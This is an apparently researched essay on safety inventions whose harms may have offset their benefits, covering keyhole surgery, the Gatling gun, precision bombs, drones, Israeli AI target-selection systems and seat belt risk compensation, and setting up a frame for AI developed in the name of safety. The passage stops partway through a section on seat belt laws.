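# Safety inventions that increased harm, and what they predict for AI built in the name of safety

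## What does it mean for a safety invention to increase harm?

A safety invention is a device, drug, design or procedure that its makers or sponsors promise will reduce harm. Seat belts, airbags and vaccines are familiar examples. The definition also covers some weapons, such as the Gatling gun, an early rapid-fire gun whose inventor hoped it would make large armies unnecessary. Most safety inventions probably do more good than harm. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the legal scholar Wiener (1998) reviewed many protective measures with injurious side effects and still thought it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had helped more than it had hurt. The most puzzling exceptions are inventions that make each use safer while deaths stay the same or rise.

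Keyhole gallbladder surgery in Maryland came close to being a safety invention that increased harm. Around 1989, surgeons there began to switch from opening the abdomen to working through a few small cuts with a camera. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994), a study in the New England Journal of Medicine, examined records from all 54 acute care hospitals in the state. The share of gallbladder patients who died in hospital fell by a third, from 0.84 percent in 1989 to 0.56 percent in 1992. But gallbladder removal also became 28 percent more common, and the number of people who died after it did not change significantly.

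### Harm per use, total harm and the counterfactual

*Harm per use* is the expected damage from one use of a thing, such as an operation, a journey or a dose. *Total harm* is that damage multiplied by the number of uses, adjusted for the kinds of use, since a thousand operations on fit thirty-year-olds carry less risk than a thousand on frail patients. Total harm can rise while harm per use falls if the number of uses grows enough.

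Suppose, for example, that surgeons perform an operation 1,000 times a year and 10 of the patients, or 1 percent, die. A new technique cuts the death rate to 0.1 percent. Patients who would once have put up with their symptoms now ask for surgery, doctors recommend it for milder cases, and soon surgeons are operating 50,000 times a year. The operation now kills 50 people a year, five times as many as before, even though it is ten times safer for each patient.

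Last year's 10 deaths are only a stand-in for the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if nobody had made the invention, or if somebody else had made it later. Perhaps the population was ageing and surgeons would have done 3,000 of the old operations anyway, with 30 deaths. Or perhaps a rival was two years away from the same technique, in which case the inventor contributed only two years of extra deaths. People get this wrong in both directions. For instance, cleaning up toxic waste sites injures some workers, but as Wiener points out, the harm to count against the cleanup is the difference between the danger of that work and the danger of whatever jobs the same people would otherwise have held.

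A *backfire* occurs when total harm is higher than it would have been without the invention. The word comes from energy economics. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner give the everyday version of the idea ("Buy a more fuel-efficient car, drive more") and trace the extreme version to Jevons, who suggested in 1865 that using energy more efficiently could lead industry to consume more of it.

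### Less benefit, no benefit, or a worse outcome

Critics of safety measures tend to run together three claims that need very different amounts of evidence. One is that the benefit was smaller than promised (a partial offset). Another is that the benefit vanished altogether (a full offset). The last is that things became worse than they would have been without the invention (a backfire). Energy economists have a convenient way to keep these apart. Stern (2020) defines the rebound effect as

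R = 1 − (actual savings ÷ potential savings),

where the potential savings are those that would follow if nobody changed how much they used the thing. Applied to the invented operation, with 10 deaths as the counterfactual, the new technique has a potential saving of 9 lives a year. What it actually saves depends on how many operations surgeons go on to perform.

| Operations a year | Deaths | Lives saved | Rebound | Verdict |
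|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 0% | as promised |
| 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 44% | partial offset |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 100% | full offset |
| 50,000 | 50 | −40 | 544% | backfire |

Road safety researchers independently arrived at almost the same formula. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) multiplies the safety gain that engineers expect by (1 + *f*), where *f* is how road users respond. This *f* is the rebound with its sign reversed. It is zero if nobody changes their behaviour, −1 if the gain disappears, below −1 if the change backfires, and positive if their response adds to the gain. A possible example of a positive *f* is the 55 mph speed limit that the United States imposed in 1974. Casualty rates fell even on roads where the limit had not changed, but so much else was happening at the time that Evans does not confidently attribute the fall to the new limit.

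Partial offsets are common. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a slippery curve faster than drivers without them, but still kept a larger margin against skidding. Evans thinks it "exceedingly improbable" that any measure people know about would leave their behaviour exactly as it was. A partial offset is therefore close to the default, and finding one is not evidence that a measure backfired.

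A full offset is harder to establish, because nobody can show that a measure had no effect, only that any effect was too small to detect. The Maryland study concluded that total deaths had not fallen, which would mean a full offset, but its numbers fit a partial offset at least as well. If deaths per operation fall by a third and operations rise by 28 percent, deaths per resident should fall by about 15 percent, a rebound of a little over half. In one state over a few years, a drop of that size is hard to tell from chance. The keyhole patients were also younger and less often acutely ill than the others, so some of the fall in deaths per operation probably reflects who was having surgery rather than how surgeons did it. The numbers do not support the idea that keyhole surgery raised the death toll.

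Evans's clearest case of a backfire is the painted crosswalk. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people crossed at the painted ones, which explains part of the gap, but drivers still hit about twice as many pedestrians there relative to the number crossing. Evans guesses that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that the approaching drivers did nothing to justify. The crosswalks increased the harm per use, whereas each use of the invented operation became safer and the trouble came from the number of uses.

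### When more deaths are worth it, and who dies

Even a true backfire need not leave the world worse off. The 49,000 additional patients in the invented example had an operation they wanted, and if it spared each of them years of pain, most of them might knowingly accept 40 additional deaths in exchange. The owner of the efficient car also benefits from the extra driving. A death count leaves out these benefits, as well as any deaths that the extra uses prevent. The Maryland study counted people who died in hospital around the time of surgery, but could not count anyone who avoided a fatal complication of gallstones because keyhole surgery had made an early operation acceptable.

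This defence works only if the people who bear the risk also get the benefit, which was not clearly true of early airbags. By 1997, according to US government figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved more people than they killed, so neither backfired. But passenger-side airbags killed about one child for every five people they saved, and those children had not weighed the risk against the benefit.

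Esty (1996), in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, reviews a book by Graham and Wiener that sorts side effects partly by who suffers them. If a protective measure creates the same type of danger for a different group of people, they call it a risk transfer. If both the danger and the group are different, they call it a risk transformation. Regulators overlook these cases most easily when the new victims are scattered or fall outside the regulator's remit, a problem Graham and Wiener call an "omitted voice". Backfires that harm such people are the worst sort, because they can't be defended on the grounds that the victims chose the extra risk or benefited from it.

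### How it happens

Six mechanisms recur. *Risk compensation* means that people act more dangerously because they are better protected, as the Swedish drivers did with studded tyres. *Expansion of use* means that people use a safer thing more often or in new places, even if they are just as careful with it. *Substitution* replaces one danger with another. For example, putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer, but Graham and Wiener's book concludes that the extra waterborne disease would probably far outweigh the gain.

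*Delayed or shared harms* arise when a safety invention benefits its user now but the damage builds up later or elsewhere. A levee that keeps one town dry can make flooding worse downstream. *Diversion* is the use of a safety tool for a harmful purpose. Alfred Nobel developed dynamite as a much safer way to handle nitroglycerin, and miners used it, but so did armies and bombers. Finally, *safeguards themselves fail*. An airbag can kill the child in front of it, and an alarm can sound so often that operators start to ignore it.

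A single invention can trigger several of these mechanisms at once, and the death toll alone doesn't show which. Evans therefore prefers the neutral term "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation", which names an explanation before anyone has established one. If deaths rise after a safety measure, someone still has to show that people took more risks and that the rise wasn't simply due to there being more people. A plausible mechanism doesn't prove net harm either. Wiener, who collected many of these examples, warns that some of the claims about them are "no doubt exaggerated".

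### Motives, sales pitches and legends

Stories about inventions that went wrong usually feature a well-meaning inventor, and it helps to separate what the inventor wanted, what the seller promised and what people said afterwards. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the blogger dynomight, recounts how Nobel told the future peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that dynamite was too weak, and that he wished to create something so destructive that war would become impossible. He seems to have been sincere, but dynamite's selling point was that it let miners and tunnellers blast rock with far less danger of blowing themselves up. Nobel was later popularly portrayed as a secret pacifist, which dynomight calls hagiography, because he showed little concern when both sides used dynamite in the Franco-Prussian War and worked on new munitions in his later years. The aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont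 has a similar reputation, although his 1904 book proposed war as the main practical use for airships.

An invention is *safety-framed* if someone justifies it to funders, users or the public by promising that it will reduce harm, whatever else it does. The inventor's private motive does not matter, because even an insincere promise of safety can bring an invention money, permission and customers it would not otherwise have had. If the promise appears only in a legend that grew up afterwards, it could not have had this effect, and any harm that followed is not an example of a safety promise gone wrong.

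### Safety-framed AI

Developers of artificial intelligence justify part of their work in this way, and their field has its own terms. A *model* is a program that has learned from data how to perform tasks such as writing text or code. Its *capabilities* are the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines *alignment* as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, so a system can be very capable and badly aligned. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power for them, because the boundary moves as the technology does. An *oversight tool* is any method or model that helps people judge, check or watch what an AI system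 does. A *monitor* is an oversight tool, often itself an AI model, that watches another system while it runs.

A *safety-framed AI capability* is an ability of an AI system, or a technique for producing one, that developers justify by promising that it will reduce harm, whether or not it does. Examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people prefer; skill at finding security holes in software so that defenders can patch them; and frontier models that a company builds partly to study their dangers.

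What would have happened otherwise matters as much with AI as it does in surgery. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean how much releasing a model adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. By that standard, a hacking tool that duplicates one already available to everyone adds very little risk, however alarming it looks on its own.

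## Did weapons meant to reduce casualties reduce them?

Richard Gatling promoted his gun mainly as a way to reduce deaths from disease. He was an inventor of farm machinery living in Indianapolis when the American Civil War began in 1861, and he watched troops leave for the front and come back sick, wounded or dead. In a letter quoted by the history site HistoryNet, he recalled that most of the dead had died of "sickness and exposure incident to the service" rather than in battle. He reasoned that a rapid-fire gun that let one man do the work of a hundred would "supersede the necessity of large armies", so fewer men would be exposed to disease in camp.

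dynomight dates these words to 1861, but Marcot, in *The Development of The Gatling Gun*, traces them to a private letter that Gatling sent to a Miss Lizzie Jarvis on 15 June 1877, after more than a decade in the arms trade. His statements from the war years are less tender. He told the Patent Office in 1862 that he wanted a light, durable, fast-firing weapon that few men could operate. In an 1863 sales pamphlet he argued that no troops would stand up to such a gun, because "men will not fight on such terms of inequality". The journalist C. J. Chivers, in a chapter of *The Gun* that appeared as VPM's *Excerpt* (2010), concludes from Gatling's records that profit drove him, although he never stopped claiming that compassion had come first.

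Buyers heard a narrower promise than the one in the letter. *The Gun of the Age*, an admiring magazine article by Rogers from 1872, listed nine advantages of the gun. The list praised its "terrible man-killing power", and its ninth point was that only three or four men had to expose their lives to do the work of several hundred riflemen. Rogers was a retired British officer whom the gun's makers were secretly paying to lecture. An 1879 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past attributes the ninth point to Gatling himself. The gun therefore counts as safety-framed, but the safety it promised was for the people firing it.

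### Who bought the gun, and who faced it

Ten weeks after the letter to Miss Jarvis, the Gatling Gun Company wrote to John W. Garrett, president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad. Garrett had cut his workers' wages that July. The American Social History Project's *The President of the B&O Railroad Announces Wage Cuts* describes the strike that followed, which began in West Virginia, spread across the country and left scores of people dead in clashes with militias and federal troops. The company regretted that it had not been able to supply guns in time. It promised that one Gatling "can clear a street or track, and keep it clear", and suggested that Garrett buy some before the next riot.

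The full text of the August letter is in a blog post, *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (Harry's Place, 2013), whose writer found no sign of how Garrett replied. The company's treasurer, Edgar T. Welles, signed the letter, so it doesn't prove what Gatling himself thought. The two men were in touch, though, as Duke University holds a letter that Gatling wrote to an Edgar Thaddeus Welles in 1880. The June letter describes a gun that needed few men as a way to keep soldiers out of hospital, whereas the August letter describes it as a way for "a few tried employees" to hold off a crowd.

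American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* cites a US Navy history that says the company's demonstrators sometimes used their guns to repel a real charge by a prospective customer's enemies. The article also says Gatling offered his gun to both the Union and the Confederacy, but HistoryNet says he offered it only to the Union, and Marcot treats the rumours of Confederate dealings as unproven.

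The Gatling gun had almost no effect on the Civil War, which inspired it. General Benjamin Butler bought a dozen for the Union, and in their first recorded action, his men fired them at unsuspecting Confederates during a lull outside Petersburg in 1864. The US Army did not place a large order until 1866, after the war had ended.

Colonial armies used the Gatling much more. According to American Heritage, the British killed 473 Zulus with a single Gatling in a few minutes in 1879. The US Cavalry used Gatlings against the Cheyenne and the Nez Perce, and an advertisement had recommended the gun for "Indian warfare" as early as 1864. The British apparently made little use of Gatlings in their 1873 campaign against the Ashanti of West Africa, according to History of War's *'We Have the Maxim'*, although HistoryNet describes them turning the guns on the Ashanti. A Pennsylvania militia unit also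 took two Gatlings to Pittsburgh during the 1877 strikes.

Rogers had predicted that the gun would soon be "indispensable" in the colonies, because it could make up for English troops who had gone home. Gatling had made a similar prediction, and in a sense it came true, since fewer soldiers could do the job. But if a small garrison with a machine gun can hold territory that once needed a regiment, governments can afford to hold more territory. Use of the gun would then expand, and most of the added deaths would be among people whom the gun's sellers did not count. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the period's colonial expansion depended on machine guns.

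The claim that people would refuse to fight against a Gatling gun was sometimes right. During the New York draft riots of 1863, the *New York Times* put three Gatlings outside its building, and by Marcot's account the mob kept away without the staff firing a shot. In 1882, 370 men with a few Gatlings held Alexandria for four days against thousands of rioters and Egyptian troops. In both cases only one side had the guns, though the Zulus also had none and attacked anyway.

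Armies would probably have acquired rapid-fire guns even if Gatling had stuck to seed planters. Union soldiers fired a rival weapon, the Ager "coffee-mill" gun, in battle in March 1862, seven months before Gatling received his patent. The Confederates had a crude repeating cannon in action by that May. The French secretly developed a 25-barrelled gun, and Hiram Maxim's gun of 1884, the first fully automatic one, used the force of its own recoil and owed little to Gatling's crank. The Ager gun overheated and jammed, so Gatling may have made a reliable machine gun available some years early, but he would be responsible only for the extra deaths in those years. His gun failed to deliver the benefit he described, but the evidence does not show that more people died because of it.

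### Why armies did not shrink

Gatling assumed that the amount of fighting was fixed. If 100 guns with crews of four can supply the firepower of 10,000 riflemen, then by his reasoning a general who needs that much firepower keeps 400 men and sends 9,600 home. But the enemy can buy guns too, and then the side that keeps and arms its other 9,600 men has the advantage. In the late nineteenth century, Russia and Turkey both bought Gatlings and fought a war with each other, as did China and Japan.

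Armies became far larger. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives figures for the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. A great power at war had an average of about 480,000 men under arms in the nineteenth century and 2.76 million in the twentieth. The share of the population in uniform doubled, from 1.7 to 3.4 percent.

Onorato and colleagues attribute the growth to railways. Before trains, an army had to live off the land it marched across, and one that numbered in the millions would soon have starved. They compared each country with itself before and after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and found that wartime forces were about two million men larger afterwards. Much else changed after 1859, including the arrival of machine guns, so the date alone is weak evidence. But countries also mobilised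 more of their people as they acquired more track, which is harder to explain by guns. An American writing in 1918, whom the paper quotes, thought the new warfare was a product "not of trenches, or machine guns, or artillery, but of railroads". Gatling was therefore wrong about the future size of armies, but his gun probably didn't cause their growth.

Once both sides had machine guns, the one-sided victories stopped. According to The National Interest's *Automatic Weapons Revolutionized Colonial Warfare*, a British-led force with Maxim guns killed 12,000 at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898 and lost fewer than fifty dead. A year later the British were fighting the Boers, who also had Maxims, and casualties were high on both sides. Exum's *Armed for a Fight*, drawing on Chivers's book, recounts that in the First World War African troops defending German East Africa used machine guns to help throw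 back a British assault, and German gunners cut down British infantry at the Somme. American Heritage repeats a claim that machine guns caused 92 percent of all casualties in that war. That can't be right, because artillery caused more than half of them, but machine guns certainly didn't reduce infantry casualties.

Alfred Nobel hoped that fear, rather than smaller armies, would reduce the harm of war. His wish for a weapon that would end war was a larger version of Gatling's 1863 sales pitch. He dismissed dynamite as too weak and, according to dynomight, later decided that no explosive would work, because the effects stopped at the battlefield. He thought war had to become as deadly for civilians at home as for the troops, and he suggested germ weapons as a way to do this. By then the theory was that such weapons would never be used, rather than that using them would do less harm. If that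 was wrong even once, the result would be the worst war in history. Nobel eventually came to think that peace also required an international agreement to act against aggressors.

### Better aim and fewer bombs

Armies did shrink, about a century after Gatling said they would. Onorato and colleagues find that the share of their population that great powers mobilised for war fell after 1970 to roughly its level before the railways, and they credit weapons that deliver explosives accurately from far away. They are less sure of this than of the railway result, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and countries may have bought cruise missiles because they already wanted smaller armies.

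A precision-guided munition is a bomb or missile that steers itself to its target, such as by following a laser beam or satellite signals. *Precision-Guided Munitions* (Ryder, 2020) states that these weapons reportedly land within about 3 metres of their aim point, and that the Pentagon defines them partly by the intention to "minimize collateral damage", meaning harm to civilians and their property. Unlike Gatling's gun, they are therefore meant to protect people in the place being attacked.

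The 1991 Gulf War made guided bombs famous, but they were only about 7 percent of the bombs used, or 17,000 against 210,000 unguided ones, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003). The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, calculated that American aircraft dropped 85 percent as much tonnage per day in that war as they had on Germany and Japan in the Second World War. The guided share rose to roughly a third in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was 68 percent, or 19,948 of 29,199 munitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003).

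Between the two Iraq wars, the number of guided bombs dropped barely changed, while the number of unguided bombs fell by more than 95 percent. If guided bombs had led air forces to bomb more, they should have dropped far more guided bombs and kept dropping unguided ones. StrategyPage attributes much of the fall in unguided bombs to better sensors and communications, which let commanders find targets that they would once have carpet-bombed. The wars were also very different, since much of the bombing in 1991 was aimed at an army dug into the desert. Still, better aim seems to have reduced the number of bombs dropped within a given war, as weapons meant to reduce casualties should.

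Calling weapons "guided" can make a campaign seem more precise than it was, though. On 21 March 2003, the first night of heavy bombing, coalition aircraft used only precision weapons to limit collateral damage, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003), but over the whole month about a third of the weapons were unguided. The guided total also included 818 cluster bombs of a single type, which steer themselves to the right place and then scatter bomblets over a wide area. Human Rights Watch calculated from the Air Force's figures that aircraft had dropped 1,276 cluster weapons in all, containing about 248,000 bomblets.

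### Accurate bombs and wrong targets

More accurate bombs protect civilians only if there are no civilians where the bombs are aimed. The US Air Force recorded 50 missions against Iraqi leaders in 2003. Human Rights Watch investigators who went to Iraq after the invasion reported that none of the 50 killed its intended target and that several killed civilians, dozens in all. American officers had located some of the leaders through their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate to about 100 metres. The bombs were accurate to a few metres, but the officers had to guess which house in the area to hit, and even perfect guidance could not have corrected a wrong guess.

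The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated how often airstrikes killed civilians in the later war against the Islamic State. For *The Uncounted*, published in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2017, they visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors, and checked their findings against the American-led coalition's records. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157, so the rate they found was 31 times higher. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they could find no Islamic State target nearby.

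The figure of 31 is probably too high for Iraq as a whole. Khan and Gopal went to places the Islamic State had controlled, and strikes on towns are likely to kill more civilians than strikes on a convoy in the desert. But even if the true national rate were a quarter of theirs, it would still be about eight times the official one. Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths, which the *New York Times* began publishing in 2021. The assessments described faulty intelligence and civilians mistaken for fighters, and none contained a finding of wrongdoing.

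A similar gap appeared in the Syrian city of Raqqa, which the coalition and its local allies took from the Islamic State in 2017. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars concluded in 2019 that coalition strikes had killed more than 1,600 civilians there, about ten times as many as the coalition had admitted by then. *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa* (2022), a study for the Pentagon by the American research institute RAND, reported that the battle left 60 to 80 percent of the city uninhabitable. American marines also fired tens of thousands of artillery shells into the city, so precision weapons did not cause all of the damage. RAND's main criticism was of broader decisions, such as how to surround and attack a city that still had people in it, rather than of individual strikes.

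These investigations show that precision weapons reduced casualties less than officials claimed. They do not show that the weapons increased casualties, because none of them compares the campaign with what would have happened without precision weapons. If the coalition had only had unguided bombs, it would almost certainly have killed more people in Raqqa and the towns of northern Iraq, unless it had decided not to attack because of the likely death toll.

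### Does cleaner war lead to more war?

Armed drones are the usual example of a weapon that might make governments too willing to use force. They let a government attack without risking a pilot's life, and they can circle for hours while their operators wait for civilians to leave. The worry resembles the one that better brakes lead drivers to speed up, except that the people who decide to use drones are not the ones in danger.

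James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested part of this idea in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They gave Americans descriptions of possible military operations, randomly varied whether drones or other forces would carry them out, and asked whether they approved. People were more willing to support drone strikes than operations with ground troops. Because of the random assignment, this is good evidence that the type of weapon changes the opinions people report in surveys. It is much weaker evidence about actual wars, because presidents can order drone strikes without majority support, and most of them wouldn't have sent an army to do the same job.

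Outside the main war zones, in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, the United States carried out about 50 drone strikes under George W. Bush and more than 500 under Barack Obama. The US government said in 2016 that 473 strikes over seven years had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, while outside groups put the number at several hundred. Whether drones increased harm depends on what Obama would have done without them, which the strike counts don't show. If he would have sent soldiers or piloted aircraft instead, drones may well have saved lives. If he would have left most of the targets alone, even a very careful drone campaign killed civilians who would otherwise have lived.

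The historian Samuel Moyn makes the broadest version of the case in *Humane* (2021). He argues that after 2001, American lawyers and activists focused on how the country fought, and had real success against torture and careless bombing. But he says this also made the war on terror easier to accept and so easier to continue, and the question of whether to fight at all dropped out of public debate. Moyn borrows a comparison from Tolstoy, who feared that reformers who made slavery gentler would only help it last.

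If humane methods halve the deaths in each year of a war, the war has to last more than twice as long before the total rises. Critics have also questioned whether humane methods prolonged the war on terror. The United States fought with great brutality in Vietnam for years, so brutality does not reliably end wars. And Americans may have lost interest in the war on terror because few of them had to serve in it, rather than because their government was killing fewer foreign civilians. Moyn is persuasive that humane rules and endless war arrived together. But to show that one caused the other, we would have to compare similar wars that differed only in how carefully the armies fought, and there are hardly any.

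### Machines that choose targets

An air force with plenty of accurate bombs can run short of targets, because staff have to identify each one, check it and work out its coordinates. *Beyond Precision*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, warns that using guided munitions in large numbers puts unprecedented demands on these staff, and suggests that AI-assisted data processing could help.

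Israel's military was already doing something like it with a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Israeli officials have defended the system as a way to attack precisely, with little harm to uninvolved people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year. With the new technology, he said, they produced 100 in a day, and the military attacked half of them.

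A second system, Lavender, identifies people as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. Officers knew from checking a sample that it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, but they often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Two of the officers said that commanders allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

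The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing thousands of people in their homes, and said it weighs the expected harm to civilians before each strike. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or the records of how people used it. But the two accounts conflict more over how carefully people checked the software's output than over what the software does, and the military's rule requiring checks does not show that people had time to do them.

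Even when it selected targets precisely, the military did not always use precise weapons. According to the officers, it preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because it did not want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. CNN reported in December 2023 that, according to American intelligence, 40 to 45 percent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza by then were unguided. The coalition used about as many munitions in the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq, a country more than a thousand times larger than Gaza, and a smaller share of them were unguided.

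Of the weapons discussed here, target-selection software is the strongest candidate for a backfire, because the people who used it describe the mechanism directly. Human analysts could find only so many places and people to attack, and the software removed that limit. But commanders also chose how many civilian deaths to accept, and those choices could have led to an enormous death toll even if analysts had drawn up the target list by hand. Israel had bombed Gaza heavily before it had these systems, and it would surely have done so again after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It is unclear how long it could have kept up the same pace if analysts had still been finding 50 targets a year.

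## Do drivers use up the safety that seat belts and better brakes give them?

Driving is the natural place to look for risk compensation because drivers, unlike officials who order airstrikes, share the danger they create. It also has some of the best evidence. The United States records every road death, and its states passed seat belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

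The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in a 1975 paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government had required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20 percent higher without these devices. But the result Peltzman was most confident about was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

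### How Peltzman reached his answer

Peltzman had to estimate how many Americans would have died in 1970 if their cars had lacked the new devices. He used data from the years before the rules to fit an equation relating the death rate to factors such as income, drinking, speed and the number of young drivers. He then put later values of those factors into the equation to predict the death rate without regulation. If the engineers were right, actual deaths should have been about a sixth below the prediction. In a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant did the comparison and "couldn't find any benefit".

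Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, a change the total did not show. There were also more accidents that killed nobody. Peltzman argued that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as alive. When a crash is less likely to kill them, they have less reason to slow down, so they use some of the added safety to travel faster. He called this driving with more "intensity". Pedestrians face the faster cars without the protection of the new safety equipment.

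Even if Peltzman was right, riskier driving cancelled out the safety gains without increasing overall harm. Economist David Henderson argues in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* that the time drivers save by driving more intensely is itself a benefit, though pedestrians don't share it.

The paper examined a package of devices, and most Americans did not wear the seat belts, so it is misleading to cite it as a study of belt use, as people often do. As late as 1985, only 19 percent of Americans wore them, according to *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026). Belts could hardly have made drivers reckless if the drivers weren't wearing them. Those drivers would have to have been responding to the other devices, and it is not obvious that improvements such as a better steering column lead many people to drive faster.

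### Wilde's thermostat

Peltzman's theory predicts that people will drive more riskily when doing so becomes less dangerous, but how much of the added safety they will use up has to be measured. Henderson compares the theory to the law of demand. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but not necessarily so much more that they spend as much as before.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that drivers use up all of the added safety. His theory of *risk homeostasis*, set out in 1982, holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at it, much as a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature. In Evans's notation, *f* would be −1 for any measure that doesn't change the target. In *Target Risk 2*, Wilde argues that antilock brakes, airbags, seat belt laws and speed limits all fail for this reason.

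Jackson explains in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* that, under the theory, making risky behaviour less rewarding overall should reduce total losses from accidents, but rules against particular risks should not. By this reasoning, a taxi company could prevent more crashes by paying its drivers by the hour than by giving them better brakes.

Some laboratory evidence supports Wilde. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes put people in a driving simulator where they could offset a change in risk by driving differently, and found that on some specific behaviours they more than offset it. But Maheshri and Winston argue that people in controlled experiments face no physical or financial danger, so they have no reason to make the trade-offs they would make on a road.

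Long-run statistics are harder for Wilde to explain. According to Maheshri and Winston, US car deaths per mile driven fell by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, or more than 90 percent in total. Wilde's target level of risk applies to each person rather than each mile, and people now drive much further, but deaths per head of population also fell by more than half between the early 1970s and 2010. Wilde could reply that the target itself fell, and perhaps it did. But unless someone can measure the target separately from the accidents, that reply could explain any fall in deaths, and the theory would no longer predict anything.

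### The attack on Peltzman's statistics

Peltzman's conclusion depended on his prediction of how many people would have died without regulation. If that prediction was too low, regulation would look useless even if it had saved thousands of people. Joksch criticized the prediction in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which also prints Peltzman's reply. Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some of his variables arbitrarily, that some of them moved together, and that important ones were missing. When he rebuilt the equations, he found them so unstable that he considered them useless for prediction. Peltzman's comparisons between places also disagreed with his results over time on important factors.

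The next year Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, questioned which deaths Peltzman had counted. More Americans were riding motorcycles, so more motorcyclists would have died even if car drivers had behaved as before. When Robertson adjusted Peltzman's model for the vehicles involved and removed some of its indirect measures, the model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians.

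Other economists then reworked Peltzman's analysis. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to his model greatly altered the result, and their own analysis suggested that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefit far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

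These critics showed that other sensible choices in the analysis could overturn the result Peltzman stated most confidently. Their work doesn't prove that drivers failed to compensate, because they, like Peltzman, had to guess what would have happened to a whole country without the rules.

Peltzman was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a longer work that appeared that December, where he described the evidence as "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking. In the interview with Strong, he calls the original study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says the argument is now about how large the response is in each case. He also says he never advised anyone not to wear a seat belt, and calls that reading of his work "ridiculous".

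### Why deaths outside the car are the test

If seat belts make people drive less carefully, more pedestrians and cyclists should die when more drivers buckle up. A driver's belt doesn't protect people outside the car, so it can affect them only by changing how people drive. A count of deaths inside cars can't answer the question because it combines two effects: belts make each crash less deadly, while careless driving would make crashes more common.

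This test could miss some compensation, because a driver who goes too fast on a deserted country road mostly endangers the people in the car. But any extra deaths among them would show up in the count of occupant deaths, and a safety measure backfires only if the two counts combined rise.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) applied the test to all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In December 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had such a law. *Secondary* laws, which let police fine a driver for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for something else, raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. *Primary* laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised it by about 22.

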